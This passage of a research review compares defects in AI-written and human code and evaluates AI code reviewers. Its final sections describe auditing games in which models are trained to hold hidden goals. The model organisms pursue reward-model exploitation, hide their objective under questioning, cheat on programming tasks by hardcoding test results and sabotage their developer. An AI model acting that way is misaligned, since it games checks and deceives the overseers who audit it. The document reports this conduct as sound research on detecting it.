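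AI and human code differ more clearly in the kinds of warnings they receive than in the number. Nearly half of the warnings in the human Python code came from one rule against using parts of a class marked as internal, which developers often do on purpose. AI code had more unused function parameters, with about 213,000 in Qwen2.5-Coder's Python compared with 27,000 in the human code. GPT-3.5 Turbo's Python had 13,419 warnings about command injection, where a user's text can become part of an operating-system command, compared with 2,243 in the human code. DeepSeek-Coder's Java had eight times as many warnings as the human code about writing sensitive data to log files. In C, the models' code had fewer warnings than the human code about buffer overflows but more about race conditions, where the result depends on the order in which two things happen.

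The AI functions were about half as long as the human functions for the same tasks. For C, dividing the security warnings by the approximate number of lines gives about 8 per 1,000 lines for people and 12 for gpt-oss, although people had more warnings in total. High-severity warnings come to about 2 per 1,000 lines for both people and Qwen2.5-Coder, and about 6 for DeepSeek-Coder. Warnings per function is the more useful measure for someone who needs one working function, unless the AI version is shorter because it leaves out part of the task, and with it any warnings that part would have caused. The researchers could not check whether the AI functions were incomplete because they had no tests for them.

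The conditions were unequal in other ways. The human programmers knew the rest of their project and could use its other functions, while the models saw only the description. The human functions came from published projects, where other developers may have reviewed and repaired them, but the AI functions were first drafts limited to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). About 16% of Qwen2.5-Coder's C functions were empty or could not be parsed, so Semgrep can't find weaknesses in them.

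All of these generators are old by 2026 standards. Improta and colleagues gave 600 of the tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and its functions were 79% to 99% as long as the human ones, depending on the language. Its functions had 933 defect warnings, compared with 947 for the human versions, and the excess of boilerplate defects had disappeared. But 30.2% of its functions had a security warning, compared with 22.7% of the human ones, and its Python code had 26 command-injection warnings, compared with 8 for the human code. The tasks were not typical, because the researchers chose ones on which at least two of the older models had several warnings of the same kind. The results suggest that the older models' short, repetitive code is a poor guide to newer models, but that command injection remains a problem.

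### Changes that coding agents made to real projects

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests (proposed code changes that maintainers accepted) from five AI agents, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot, in popular open-source projects. For each one, they looked for a repair in the next 30 days that edited one of the same files. Human annotators and an AI judge then decided whether the repair corrected something the earlier change had introduced.

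Of 2,012 agent changes merged in the first half of 2025, 74 (3.7%) needed such a repair, compared with 95 of 4,063 human changes (2.3%). Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent changes as for human changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) reached a different result with data from the same collection of pull requests, AIDev. It compared how often 2,275 merged agent changes and 2,275 human ones introduced bugs in Python projects. The agents' changes were as likely as the human ones to introduce bugs or less likely, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The study covers only Python, its data runs until November 2025, and it measures defects differently. Any of these could explain the disagreement.

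Both comparisons count only defects that somebody noticed. Agents opened about 70% of the verified repairs to their own changes, so a user who keeps asking an agent for improvements could raise the repair rate even if the original code was no worse. The amount of review may also differ. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review. If human changes received more review, reviewers would have caught some of their defects before merging, and the gap would partly reflect that review rather than how well the code was first written. The 1.62 figure comes from comparing changes within the same projects, without matching them by size or purpose.

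Studies of merged code also miss the changes that maintainers rejected. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 1,497 of 3,225 fixes from four agents (46%) were rejected. Not all of these were faulty. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite another study in which only 36% of rejected agent pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent. An auditor who receives an agent's output directly should still expect more defects than studies of merged code report.

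The "human" group may also include AI code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified agent changes by marks such as a branch name, a bot account or a line crediting Claude, and counted all other changes as human. AI code that a developer pasted in without a mark would therefore count as human, which would make the two groups look more alike. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* relied on inference instead of such marks.

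That study (2026) compared code in real projects that was probably written by AI with matched human code. According to Improta and colleagues, its researchers identified the AI code using simple rules and a language model. They found that the AI code was similar in structure to the human code but had more comments. If the language model used comments as a clue to authorship, the finding about comments is partly circular. The study also found that changes involving AI needed more modification later. A study by Rahman and Shihab, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that agent code was modified less often than human code, but that a larger share of the modifications were corrections.

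### Kinds of defect attributed to AI code

The easiest defects to recognize are references to things that don't exist. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined 302,579 changes credited to five AI assistants in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. They ran static analyzers before and after each change and found 28,931 new correctness problems, of which 23,856 were undefined names. In one case, the agent Devin added a call that passed a variable, `cache`, that the function never defined. The program would have failed whenever it reached that line, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix the error. All the correctness problems came from 1,650 changes, so many of the undefined names probably share a cause.

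Invented packages and library functions belong here too. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) mention them in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, an earlier version of the Improta study, as a feature of AI code that existing defect categories may not describe well, but they did not count them. A tool that is given only one function often can't distinguish an invented helper function from one that exists elsewhere in the project.

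A misread requirement can produce code that runs without errors. In Mahmud's trial of AI reviewers, one reviewer described a module that computed XOR where the specification asked for XNOR, its opposite. An unused parameter can also be a sign of a misread requirement. If the specification gives a function a time limit as a parameter and the function ignores it, an analyzer reports an unused parameter, but the real defect is that the function may run forever.

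The evidence on missing edge cases is mixed. DeepSeek-Coder's C code had 17,010 warnings for ignoring return values, which many C functions use to report failure. The most common problem in Liu and colleagues' data was code that catches every error. For example, Claude Code wrote code for the web archiving program ArchiveBox that silently continued if it could not load a data file. But in Python, human-written code had 13,157 security warnings about poor handling of unusual conditions, compared with 1,539 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's code.

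Authorization defects let a user do something the application should forbid. A web page that shows any customer's invoice to anyone who types in the invoice number has such a defect, even if the code contains no dangerous operation. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri of Airbnb found these defects heavily over-represented among the company's confirmed vulnerabilities, and attribute this partly to how the company finds vulnerabilities. Their data does not separate AI-generated code from human-written code, so it doesn't show whether models omit authorization checks more often than people do.

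A model may duplicate code needlessly, for instance by writing a new function for reading dates when the project already has one. The program may work at first, but a later fix to one copy can leave the other wrong. The study of likely AI code found that other files reused this code less than human-written code. This is consistent with duplication, but it could also mean that developers use AI for code that nothing else needs.

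Errors in code that looks reasonable but does the wrong thing are the hardest to count. They break no general rule, so static analyzers usually miss them. Mahmud suggests that they are hard for reviewers to catch too, because the model generated the surrounding code to look right. Counting them requires tests or a careful reading of the specification.

### Functional errors in AI-generated RTL

Hardware studies more often use simulation to find errors, which avoids relying on static analyzers with unknown recall. RTLRepairBench, a set of repair tasks, includes modules that Qwen2.5-Coder models wrote for VerilogEval v2 tasks and that failed simulation. The 97 generator failures in Mahmud's suite come from this collection.

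The 97 failures and the suite as a whole do not show how often each kind of error occurs, because Mahmud kept one pair per design and did not sort the failures by kind. He also removed tasks whose specification was incomplete or contradicted the reference solution. This improves the ground truth but excludes the tasks on which a generator is most likely to misinterpret what its user wants. The collection also omits any faulty module that passed the simulation tests.

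Mahmud does list features of RTL that make its errors different from those in software. They include stored values that change on a clock signal, the way a circuit resets, and rules for the number of bits in a calculation. Verilog, a common RTL language, also has two kinds of assignment. A non-blocking assignment (`<=`) reads the old values before anything changes, while a blocking assignment (`=`) takes effect at once. Both versions below are legal code that might run on each clock signal:

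```verilog
// Swaps a and b
a <= b;
b <= a;

// Copies b into a and leaves b unchanged
a = b;
b = a;
```

If the specification asks for a swap, the second version is wrong, and a reader who knows only ordinary programming languages may not see why the first one works.

The failures come from older models that wrote each module in a single attempt. Newer agents such as Verkor's simulate their designs, so the mistakes that remain probably involve rarer conditions and more interaction between modules, but none of the surveys described here includes a count of them.

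### Counting defects with an unmeasured tool

Suppose a tester wants seeded faults to match the mix of defects in AI-generated code, and takes the proportions from a survey that used Semgrep. Because the survey's data came from Semgrep, the suite will contain the kinds of defect that Semgrep reports and few of those it misses. Semgrep, or a similar tool, will then score well on it.

Morkonda and colleagues gave seven AI tools 81 Python programming tasks, each designed to invite one of 12 kinds of weakness, and checked the results with the static analyzer CodeQL. CodeQL found no instances of six kinds, which account for 45 of the 81 tasks, and it had no rules for three of those six. This did not prove the code was free of them, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to search for the six kinds instead.

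GPT-4o was also one of the seven generators, so it judged some of its own code. Its recall was unknown too, and probably lower because it was instructed to report only weaknesses it was highly confident about. The researchers report that most of the vulnerable code had critical or high-severity weaknesses, but 75 of the 81 tasks were designed to elicit weaknesses of that severity.

Liu and colleagues report 100% recall for their method of finding problems, but they measured it on a sample of 99 problems that the analyzers had reported. Such a sample can't contain a missed defect, so the method would score 100% however many it had overlooked. The useful figure is the 86% precision, which comes from their judgment that about 85 of the 99 problems were real.

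Improta and colleagues argue that an analyzer's false alarms cancel out because the same tool examines human and AI code. This holds only if the tool makes errors at the same rates on both, and missed defects matter as much as false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 human functions and 200 of 1,000 AI functions are defective. An analyzer has a 2% false-alarm rate on both, but it finds 30% of the defective human functions and only 15% of the defective AI ones, because more of the defective AI functions look plausible but do the wrong thing. It flags 48 human functions (30 defective and 18 sound) and 46 AI functions (30 defective and 16 sound). The analyzer therefore flags slightly fewer AI functions, even though twice as many are defective.

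Such low recall is realistic, since static analyzers found very few of the recorded Java bugs in Defects4J. Running the tool before and after a change shows which change caused a warning, but it cannot reveal defects that cause no warning. Liu and colleagues used this method, and *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) applies it to 1,210 merged agent fixes. Tests and later repairs give independent but incomplete evidence. The best check would be for experts to examine a random sample of AI-generated functions against their specifications, including functions with no warnings.

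### Kinds that Juliet and simple mutants leave out

The table compares these kinds of defect with the contents of the NSA's Juliet suite and of single-change mutants.

| Kind of defect | In Juliet | In simple mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection, leaks of sensitive data | Yes, in small programs | Rarely |
| Buffer overflow | Yes, a very large class | Sometimes, by changing a limit |
| Ignored errors | Yes, as part of error handling | Sometimes, by deleting a check |
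| Invented names or packages | No, the programs have to compile | No |
| Misread requirement | No | Only if one small change causes it, such as XOR for XNOR |
| Missing authorization check | General authentication flaws only | Only by deleting or reversing an existing check |
| Needless duplication | No | No |
| Wrong clocking, reset or bit width in RTL | No | Only if the tool has an operator for it |

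Juliet covers several of the security weaknesses that Improta and colleagues found more often in AI code than in human code, but in different proportions. It has far more test cases for buffer handling than for information leaks. Code from the older models triggered fewer buffer-overflow warnings than human code and, in Java, many more warnings about sensitive data in logs. A tester can correct for this difference by weighting the classes of weakness.

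Weighting can't make up for kinds of defects that have no test cases. Juliet's programs have no specification of a larger application, so they can't test whether a reviewer notices a misread requirement or knows which users may see an invoice. They also have no surrounding project, so they can't test whether a reviewer notices that new code duplicates an existing function. Mutants of a real program have a surrounding project and sometimes a specification, but each differs from the correct program in only one small place. When a model gets a requirement wrong, it may write 40 consistent lines that solve the wrong problem, and no single small change to the correct program would produce them.

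The defects a mutation tool can create depend on the starting program. If a correct program checks a user's permission in one line, the tool can delete that line to create a realistic authorization defect. But it has no line to delete when the correct solution would need a new permission system that the generator never wrote. To include such cases, a tester has to collect a generator's own failures, as RTLRepairBench does, and keep the specification with each one.

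## Controlled trials of AI reviewers

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an AI reviewer that OpenAI built for code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family, reads a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, then attaches comments to the lines it flags as wrong. The researchers tested it both on bugs that people had inserted and on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. These models are now old, but the experiments show how much a reviewer's score depends on where the bugs came from.

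The researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's Python answers. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in code review, and these descriptions became the ground truth. The researchers also asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. The natural errors came from ordinary ChatGPT answers in which a contractor had already pointed out a clear problem.

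CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than a second group of contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each answer and could run the code. Blinded raters preferred the AI reviews more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. On natural errors, they preferred CriticGPT's reviews to the contractors' 63% of the time, but this figure does not measure recall.

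In NIST's Wireshark trial, static analyzers found injected faults more often than native ones. In the CriticGPT trial, the inserted bugs were more severe than the natural errors and harder for people to catch, because contractors had designed them to escape a critic, while somebody had already caught every natural error in the set. Results on the natural set therefore don't measure how well CriticGPT finds errors that people overlook.

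Another experiment came closer to measuring this because it used errors exposed by tests, so it was not limited to errors that a person had noticed. The researchers collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions to hard programming-contest problems, where one solution passed the problem's tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code. Reviews from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly.

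Most of CriticGPT's training also used inserted bugs, and it learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs. The basic version of CriticGPT could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on natural errors, even though it was better at finding inserted bugs. A test with only inserted bugs would have missed this weakness. The researchers later added a search for longer reviews, which made CriticGPT more thorough.

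### Generator errors and mutants in the same designs

Mahmud compared the two sources of fault more directly. His twelve AI reviewers judged the 114 matched pairs of chip modules in November 2026 and could not run a simulator. The table shows their errors, and the last column shows the number of faulty modules for which the reviewer also named the real defect.

| Reviewer | Faulty modules missed, of 114 | Correct modules rejected, of 114 | Real defect named, of 114 |
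|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking | 3 | 2 | 110 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 110 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 6 | 113 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 15 | 111 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 13 | 110 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 17 | 107 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 18 | 108 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 33 | 105 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 44 | 107 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 61 | 103 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 67 | 103 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 47 | 47 |

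Eleven of the twelve reviewers missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. The twelfth, Llama 3.3 70B, made about half of all misses. The other eleven together missed 2.3% of the faulty modules and rejected 22% of the correct ones.

Mahmud also had a mutant of the correct module, with one operator or constant changed, for 42 of the designs with a generator error. Twelve reviewers judged each fault, missing the generator error in 28 of 504 judgments (5.6%) and the mutant in 9 of 504 (1.8%). An auditor who had tested the reviewers only on mutants would therefore expect about a third as many misses on generator errors as they made. The gap remains without the weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, with 19 misses on generator errors and 5 on mutants, each out of 462 judgments.

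The miss rate also varied by the kind of mutant. Across all 50 mutants, six of the ten misses involved one mutation operator, which swaps the two outcomes of a conditional expression. The reviewers missed 5% of these mutants and 0.8% of the others. A suite with more of these swaps would give a miss rate close to the one for generator errors, but the match would be a coincidence and might not hold for another reviewer.

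The gap is less certain than it would be with 504 independent judgments, because the twelve reviewers all judged the same 42 faults. Apart from Llama's, the 19 misses on generator errors could all come from three unusually hard designs. Mahmud reports that a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, but his test treats the judgments as independent. Resampling whole designs would give a fairer estimate.

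The six pairs that Mahmud removed from the original suite caused half of the apparent misses. Three of them contained explicit time delays, which affect the simulation but not the finished circuit. Five of Gemini 3.1 Pro's six apparent misses were errors in the answer list.

The suite also covers only small modules and one older family of generators. *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* (Mhatre, Nader and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that larger programs are harder. The researchers tested ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 on C++ and Python bugs. All three models did well on short teaching examples and worse on bugs from production software such as OpenSSL, NumPy and pandas, even though the researchers named suspicious functions and described a failing test when a model got stuck. Because of these hints, the results do not measure unaided recall.

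### Why reviewers reject correct code

Mahmud read the reviewers' explanations and found three common causes of false alarms: reviewers misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements about timing or reset, or objected to legal syntax. For example, one correct module shifts a 4-bit number to the left and stores the result in 8 bits. Verilog widens the number to 8 bits before shifting it, so no bits are lost. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected the module with 98% confidence, claiming that the shift would cut off the upper bits.

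All twelve reviewers rejected one module that was labeled correct, and they were right. Its specification includes a truth table that requires an output of 1 for an input where the module gives 0, but the module passed its test anyway. The table above still counts these 12 rejections as false alarms, including one of Claude Haiku 5.5's only two.

CriticGPT's reviews also contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than the human ones, and models that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, the rate of invented bugs was between the human and AI rates. In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who checked the answer with its review substantially lowered the rating in only 24% of cases.

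In Mahmud's trial, the order of the verdict and the reason affected the false-alarm rate. His original prompt asked for the verdict first. Because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, a reason written after the verdict can't affect it. When he asked for the reason first and told the reviewers to trace the logic step by step, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. He then tested the two changes separately on the three models that had gained the most. Putting the reason first raised their accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points, while asking for step-by-step tracing after the verdict lowered it by about 1 point.

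GPT-4.1's approvals became less reliable as its accuracy rose. Its false alarms fell from 67 to 22, but its misses rose from 2 to 10. Of the modules it passed, 10% were faulty, up from 4%, so an auditor who relies on approvals would be worse off with the more accurate version. Gemma 4 31B's false alarms fell from 44 to 18, while its misses stayed at 4.

Better prompts may not always help. Mahmud cites a 2026 study by Jin and Chen in which language models also tended to reject correct Python code, and more detailed prompts sometimes made this worse.

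Asking the same reviewer several times did not improve accuracy either. Mahmud had Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.4 each review every module five times and took the majority verdict. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 percentage points. Each reviewer gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of the 228 modules, and GPT-5.4 was wrong all five times on 28 of them, so most of the errors were systematic.

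Different models make different errors, so comparing their verdicts is more useful. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 modules, and 217 of those shared verdicts were right. An engineer could simulate only the nine modules on which they disagreed, but the two shared errors would go undetected. Mahmud also measured this agreement on the same suite on which these two models had scored among the best.

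### Correct verdicts for wrong reasons

A reviewer that rejects 59% of correct modules would also flag about 59% of faulty ones even if it never noticed a defect. Mahmud therefore checked the explanations for all 1,309 faulty modules that the reviewers had flagged. He gave two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the specification, both modules and the failed simulation, but not the identity of the reviewer that wrote the explanation. The judges classified each explanation as naming the real defect, claiming one that did not exist, or being too vague to tell. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled most of the disagreements.

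By this count, 1,234 explanations (94%) named the real defect, 50 made a false claim and 23 were vague. The judges could not settle the other two. GPT-4.1 named the real defect in 103 of the 112 faulty modules it flagged, so its high recall mostly reflects defects it actually found, though it also flags sound code.

One faulty module shows how a score based on verdicts alone can mislead. Its specification requires all stored values to change on the clock signal, but the module resets as soon as the reset signal rises. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 got credit for rejecting the module, but they rejected it because of a legal output declaration and did not mention the reset. An engineer who followed their advice would have rewritten a harmless line and left the defect in place. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly accepted the declaration but overlooked the reset, its only miss in the suite.

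The judges also make errors. They agreed on 93% of the explanations, and each was more generous to reviewers from its own developer, by up to 9 percentage points. A person checked all 50 supposed false claims and overturned two. A sample of 96 accepted explanations contained no invented defects, which suggests that the judges rarely accepted completely wrong explanations. But they also accepted explanations that identified only part of the defect.

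McAleese and colleagues built this requirement into their scoring from the start. They gave raters a description of each inserted bug and asked whether the review pointed out that bug. Raters agreed with each other more often on this question than on whether a review was thorough or contained trivial complaints. This is an advantage of seeded faults, because the person who plants a fault can say exactly what a correct report should contain.

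### Faults planted in large programs

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested AI systems on much larger programs. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems each ran for about 143 hours without human help and had to find and repair vulnerabilities in real C and Java software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by researchers who include competitors and organizers, reports that the organizers wrote most of the vulnerabilities by hand. They based these on past bugs but made them new so that language models could not have seen them in training. A few were native vulnerabilities the organizers already knew about.

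The systems found 54 of the 63 known vulnerabilities (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the total as 70 and later corrected it. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* uses the old total, so its rates are lower (77% and 61%).

The 86% is the combined result of seven systems, so any single system's recall was at most that high. Finding vulnerabilities was also easier in some tasks than in a full audit, because in 30 of the 63 cases the system had information placing the fault in or near a recent change to the program. The changes with known faults altered 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without altered 3,200 to more than a million. Anyone who knew this could have guessed from the size of a change whether it contained a known fault.

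The systems combined language models with fuzzers and other tools, so the result does not measure AI review alone. To see how hard the faults were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on them under favorable conditions. It found 34 of the 63 faults, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The fuzzer therefore missed at least 20 of the 54 faults that the teams found.

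Some of the misses may be due to outages. Two of the leading systems stopped working partway through the final, and the winning system was unavailable for every task involving one Java program. A team's score therefore reflects how reliably its system ran as well as how well it found faults.

The systems also found 18 vulnerabilities that the organizers had not planted. This shows that they could find native defects, but not how many they missed. Two thirds of the 18 were in Java, compared with just over a third of the known vulnerabilities.

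In the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 planted vulnerabilities (37% of the total) and repaired 15 (25%), according to DARPA (2024). They also found one native bug, in SQLite. The share found rose to 86% in the final, but the tasks and rules were different. The semifinal ran in a tightly restricted environment, while finalists could set up their own systems on rented servers. The increase therefore does not measure progress in AI alone.

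To claim a vulnerability, a team had to submit an input that made the program crash or fail in some other visible way. This removes the problem of wrong reasons, since the input demonstrates a real failure, though it doesn't test whether the system understood the cause. It also means the final provides no false-alarm rate comparable to Mahmud's. The organizers gave the teams 13 written reports to judge, of which 8 described real vulnerabilities and 5 did not. Five false reports are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate reliably, because even a system that rejected all five could, at 95% confidence, accept up to 45% of such reports.

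### A developer's own recall figure

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement, *Introducing Aardvark*, claims that Aardvark, an AI agent that searches software for vulnerabilities, found 92% of "known and synthetically-introduced vulnerabilities" in a set of test programs. The announcement omits the number of vulnerabilities and the false-alarm rate, and does not explain how OpenAI made or scored the test. The 95% confidence interval would be 74% to 99% if Aardvark found 23 of 25 vulnerabilities, but 90% to 94% if it found 920 of 1,000.

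The figure also combines synthetic and known vulnerabilities, which may differ in difficulty. If three quarters were synthetic and Aardvark found all of those, it would have found only 68% of the known ones. An auditor could judge whether the synthetic vulnerabilities had raised the score only if OpenAI published the two rates separately.

Aardvark tries to trigger each suspected vulnerability in an isolated copy of the program, which should reduce false alarms. OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security in March 2026. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches Codex Security, Scanning 1.2 Million Code Commits* reports that the agent's false-positive rate is less than half that of the early prototype. Without knowing the prototype's rate, we can't tell whether the rate fell from, for example, 80% to below 40% or from 4% to below 2%.

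### Comparing the trials

The headline figures from these trials can't be ranked against one another, because the testers counted different things as a success.

| | Seeded faults found | Native defects found | False alarms | What counts as a find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | More than contractors found | No comparable recall figure | More than in human reviews | A review that points out the bug |
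| Mahmud, 42 designs with both kinds of fault | 98.2% of mutants | 94.4% of generator errors | 21% to 22% of correct modules | A verdict of "buggy" |
| DARPA | 86%, seven systems together, including a few native faults | 18, out of an unknown number | No rate for vulnerability claims | An input that makes the program fail |
| OpenAI's Aardvark | 92%, seeded and known together | Not given separately | No rate given | Not stated |

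Only Mahmud's trial gives recall on both kinds of fault in the same designs, together with a false-alarm rate. It also used the smallest programs. An auditor of a large system could combine its method with DARPA's and require a failing simulation for every reported defect. This would remove most of GPT-4.1's 67 false alarms, because the correct modules would pass. It would also discard real defects that the reviewer described correctly but could not trigger, so the auditor would need to keep those reports for a person to check.

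## AI models trained with hidden flaws to test auditors

Testers can also plant a flaw in an AI model. They train the model to have a hidden goal or habit, give it to investigators who don't know what the flaw is, and score whether the investigators identify the flaw. Researchers call this an *auditing game*. The ground truth is a description of a behavior instead of a line of code, so a person or another AI model has to judge whether an investigator's answer matches it.

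AI companies audit their models before release for tendencies such as flattering users or pursuing hidden goals. Like an empty defect list, an audit that finds nothing could mean that there are no flaws or that the audit missed them. Auditing games, which test auditors on models trained with hidden flaws, are meant to show how much such audits miss.

### One hidden objective and four teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four human teams looked for a language model's hidden objective, and three found it. The objective was to exploit errors in *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters.

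Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. They followed the same three stages of training:

1. Train the model on invented documents that describe 52 supposed errors of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes or for answers that end with a film recommendation.
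2. Train it to exploit these errors in its own answers.
3. Train it not to reveal the objective under questioning.

The researchers left five of the errors out of the second stage, so the model had read about them but never practiced exploiting them. The second stage still made it exploit those five more often, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors it practiced.

Marks and colleagues had found a way around the concealment training, which covered only what the model writes as an assistant. When they had the model write the user's next message, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about reward-model errors. When they had it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. Both techniques almost never worked in the replication, even though the documents and the objective were the same. The result of three teams out of four therefore applies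 to one particular model, and a small change in training might have produced a different result.

### AI agents as investigators

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) replaces the human teams with AI agents, so researchers can repeat the game. One agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that read its internal activity. It solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts and often fixated on an early hypothesis.

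Running many of these agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 43% of the time. If the combined system used many more than four agents, then either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the system sometimes failed to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. Anthropic acknowledges that the results may be unrepresentative because it developed the agent on this same game.

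A second agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for any concerning behavior. It found 7 of 10 implanted behaviors (95% confidence interval 35% to 93%), and a person had to review the many conversations it flagged. A third agent writes tests for a behavior that a researcher has already named. Its tests distinguished models with the behavior from models without it in 88% of runs, but this does not measure detection because the agent was told what to look for.

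### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior is favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is inventing citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety. They implanted each behavior by training models on either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced four models for each behavior.

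The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It examined each target model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if an AI judge matched any of them to the hidden behavior. The table gives the success rates for some of the 13 sets of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
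| Model continues many automatically written texts | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's messages in many automatically written conversations | 53.2% |
| Model continues many answers that start with words chosen for it | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Answers from a version of the model pushed toward honesty | 22.3% |

Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest version, trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, and 22.2% on the hardest, trained on conversations with the stronger method. The best tool succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents, but only about 31% on models trained on conversations, a figure inferred from the published averages. A tester who had built only document-trained models would have greatly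 overrated the tool.

The experiment took more than 11,000 runs but covers only 14 behaviors. Repeated runs on one model show how consistent the investigator is on that model, not how well it would find other flaws. An investigator that always found 5 of the 14 behaviors and never the rest would score 36%, and so would one with a 36% chance of finding each. Ten independent runs would raise the second investigator's chance of finding each behavior at least once to 99%, but the first would still miss nine behaviors. In AuditBench, the investigator with no extra tools found the animal-welfare behavior in 60 of 64 runs, but it succeeded in only 1 of 16 on one version of the model trained to oppose AI regulation. Combining runs would add little in the first case and might not add much in the second.

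The 35.5% is useful for comparing tools on the same models. It doesn't estimate the share of hidden flaws that an audit of a new model would catch, because the 14 behaviors are not a sample of real flaws.

The investigator also knew that each model had a planted behavior, and it always had to guess. A run could succeed even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong, so the success rate does not show how often the investigator would flag a sound model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include sound models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. With only two benign models, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. The saboteurs were also easier to catch than AuditBench's models because nobody had trained them to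 conceal their behavior.

### Useful tools that did not help the agent

Some tools produced good evidence that the AuditBench agent failed to use. In two thirds of the runs where simple text completion was available, the agent never tried it. The versions in the table worked better partly because another model wrote dozens of varied prompts at once, so the agent did not have to write them.

Petri's summaries helped the agent find some behaviors but made it less likely to find others. With the summaries, it found the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found the animal-welfare behavior in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often. In half of their runs, they used their questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised.

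In other cases the agents saw the evidence but misread it. One model becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents took it for flattery. Another model cheats on impossible programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results. A *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into labeled features, pointed to programming-contest problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for cheating.

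Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. For now, testing a tool alone can overstate what an audit with that tool would find.

### Traces that implanting leaves behind

Researchers usually implant a behavior by *narrow fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on examples that all concern one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that this can make the flaw much easier to find. They ran 10,000 unrelated texts through a model before and after the fine-tuning and calculated the average change in its internal activity at each of the first five tokens:

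δ(j) = average of [h_after(j) − h_before(j)]

Here h(j) is the list of numbers that the model's middle layer computes at token j. Although the texts were unrelated to the implanted subject, δ was related to it. The researchers translated δ into words and also added a multiple of it to the model's activity while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice produced a pitch for high-growth stocks.

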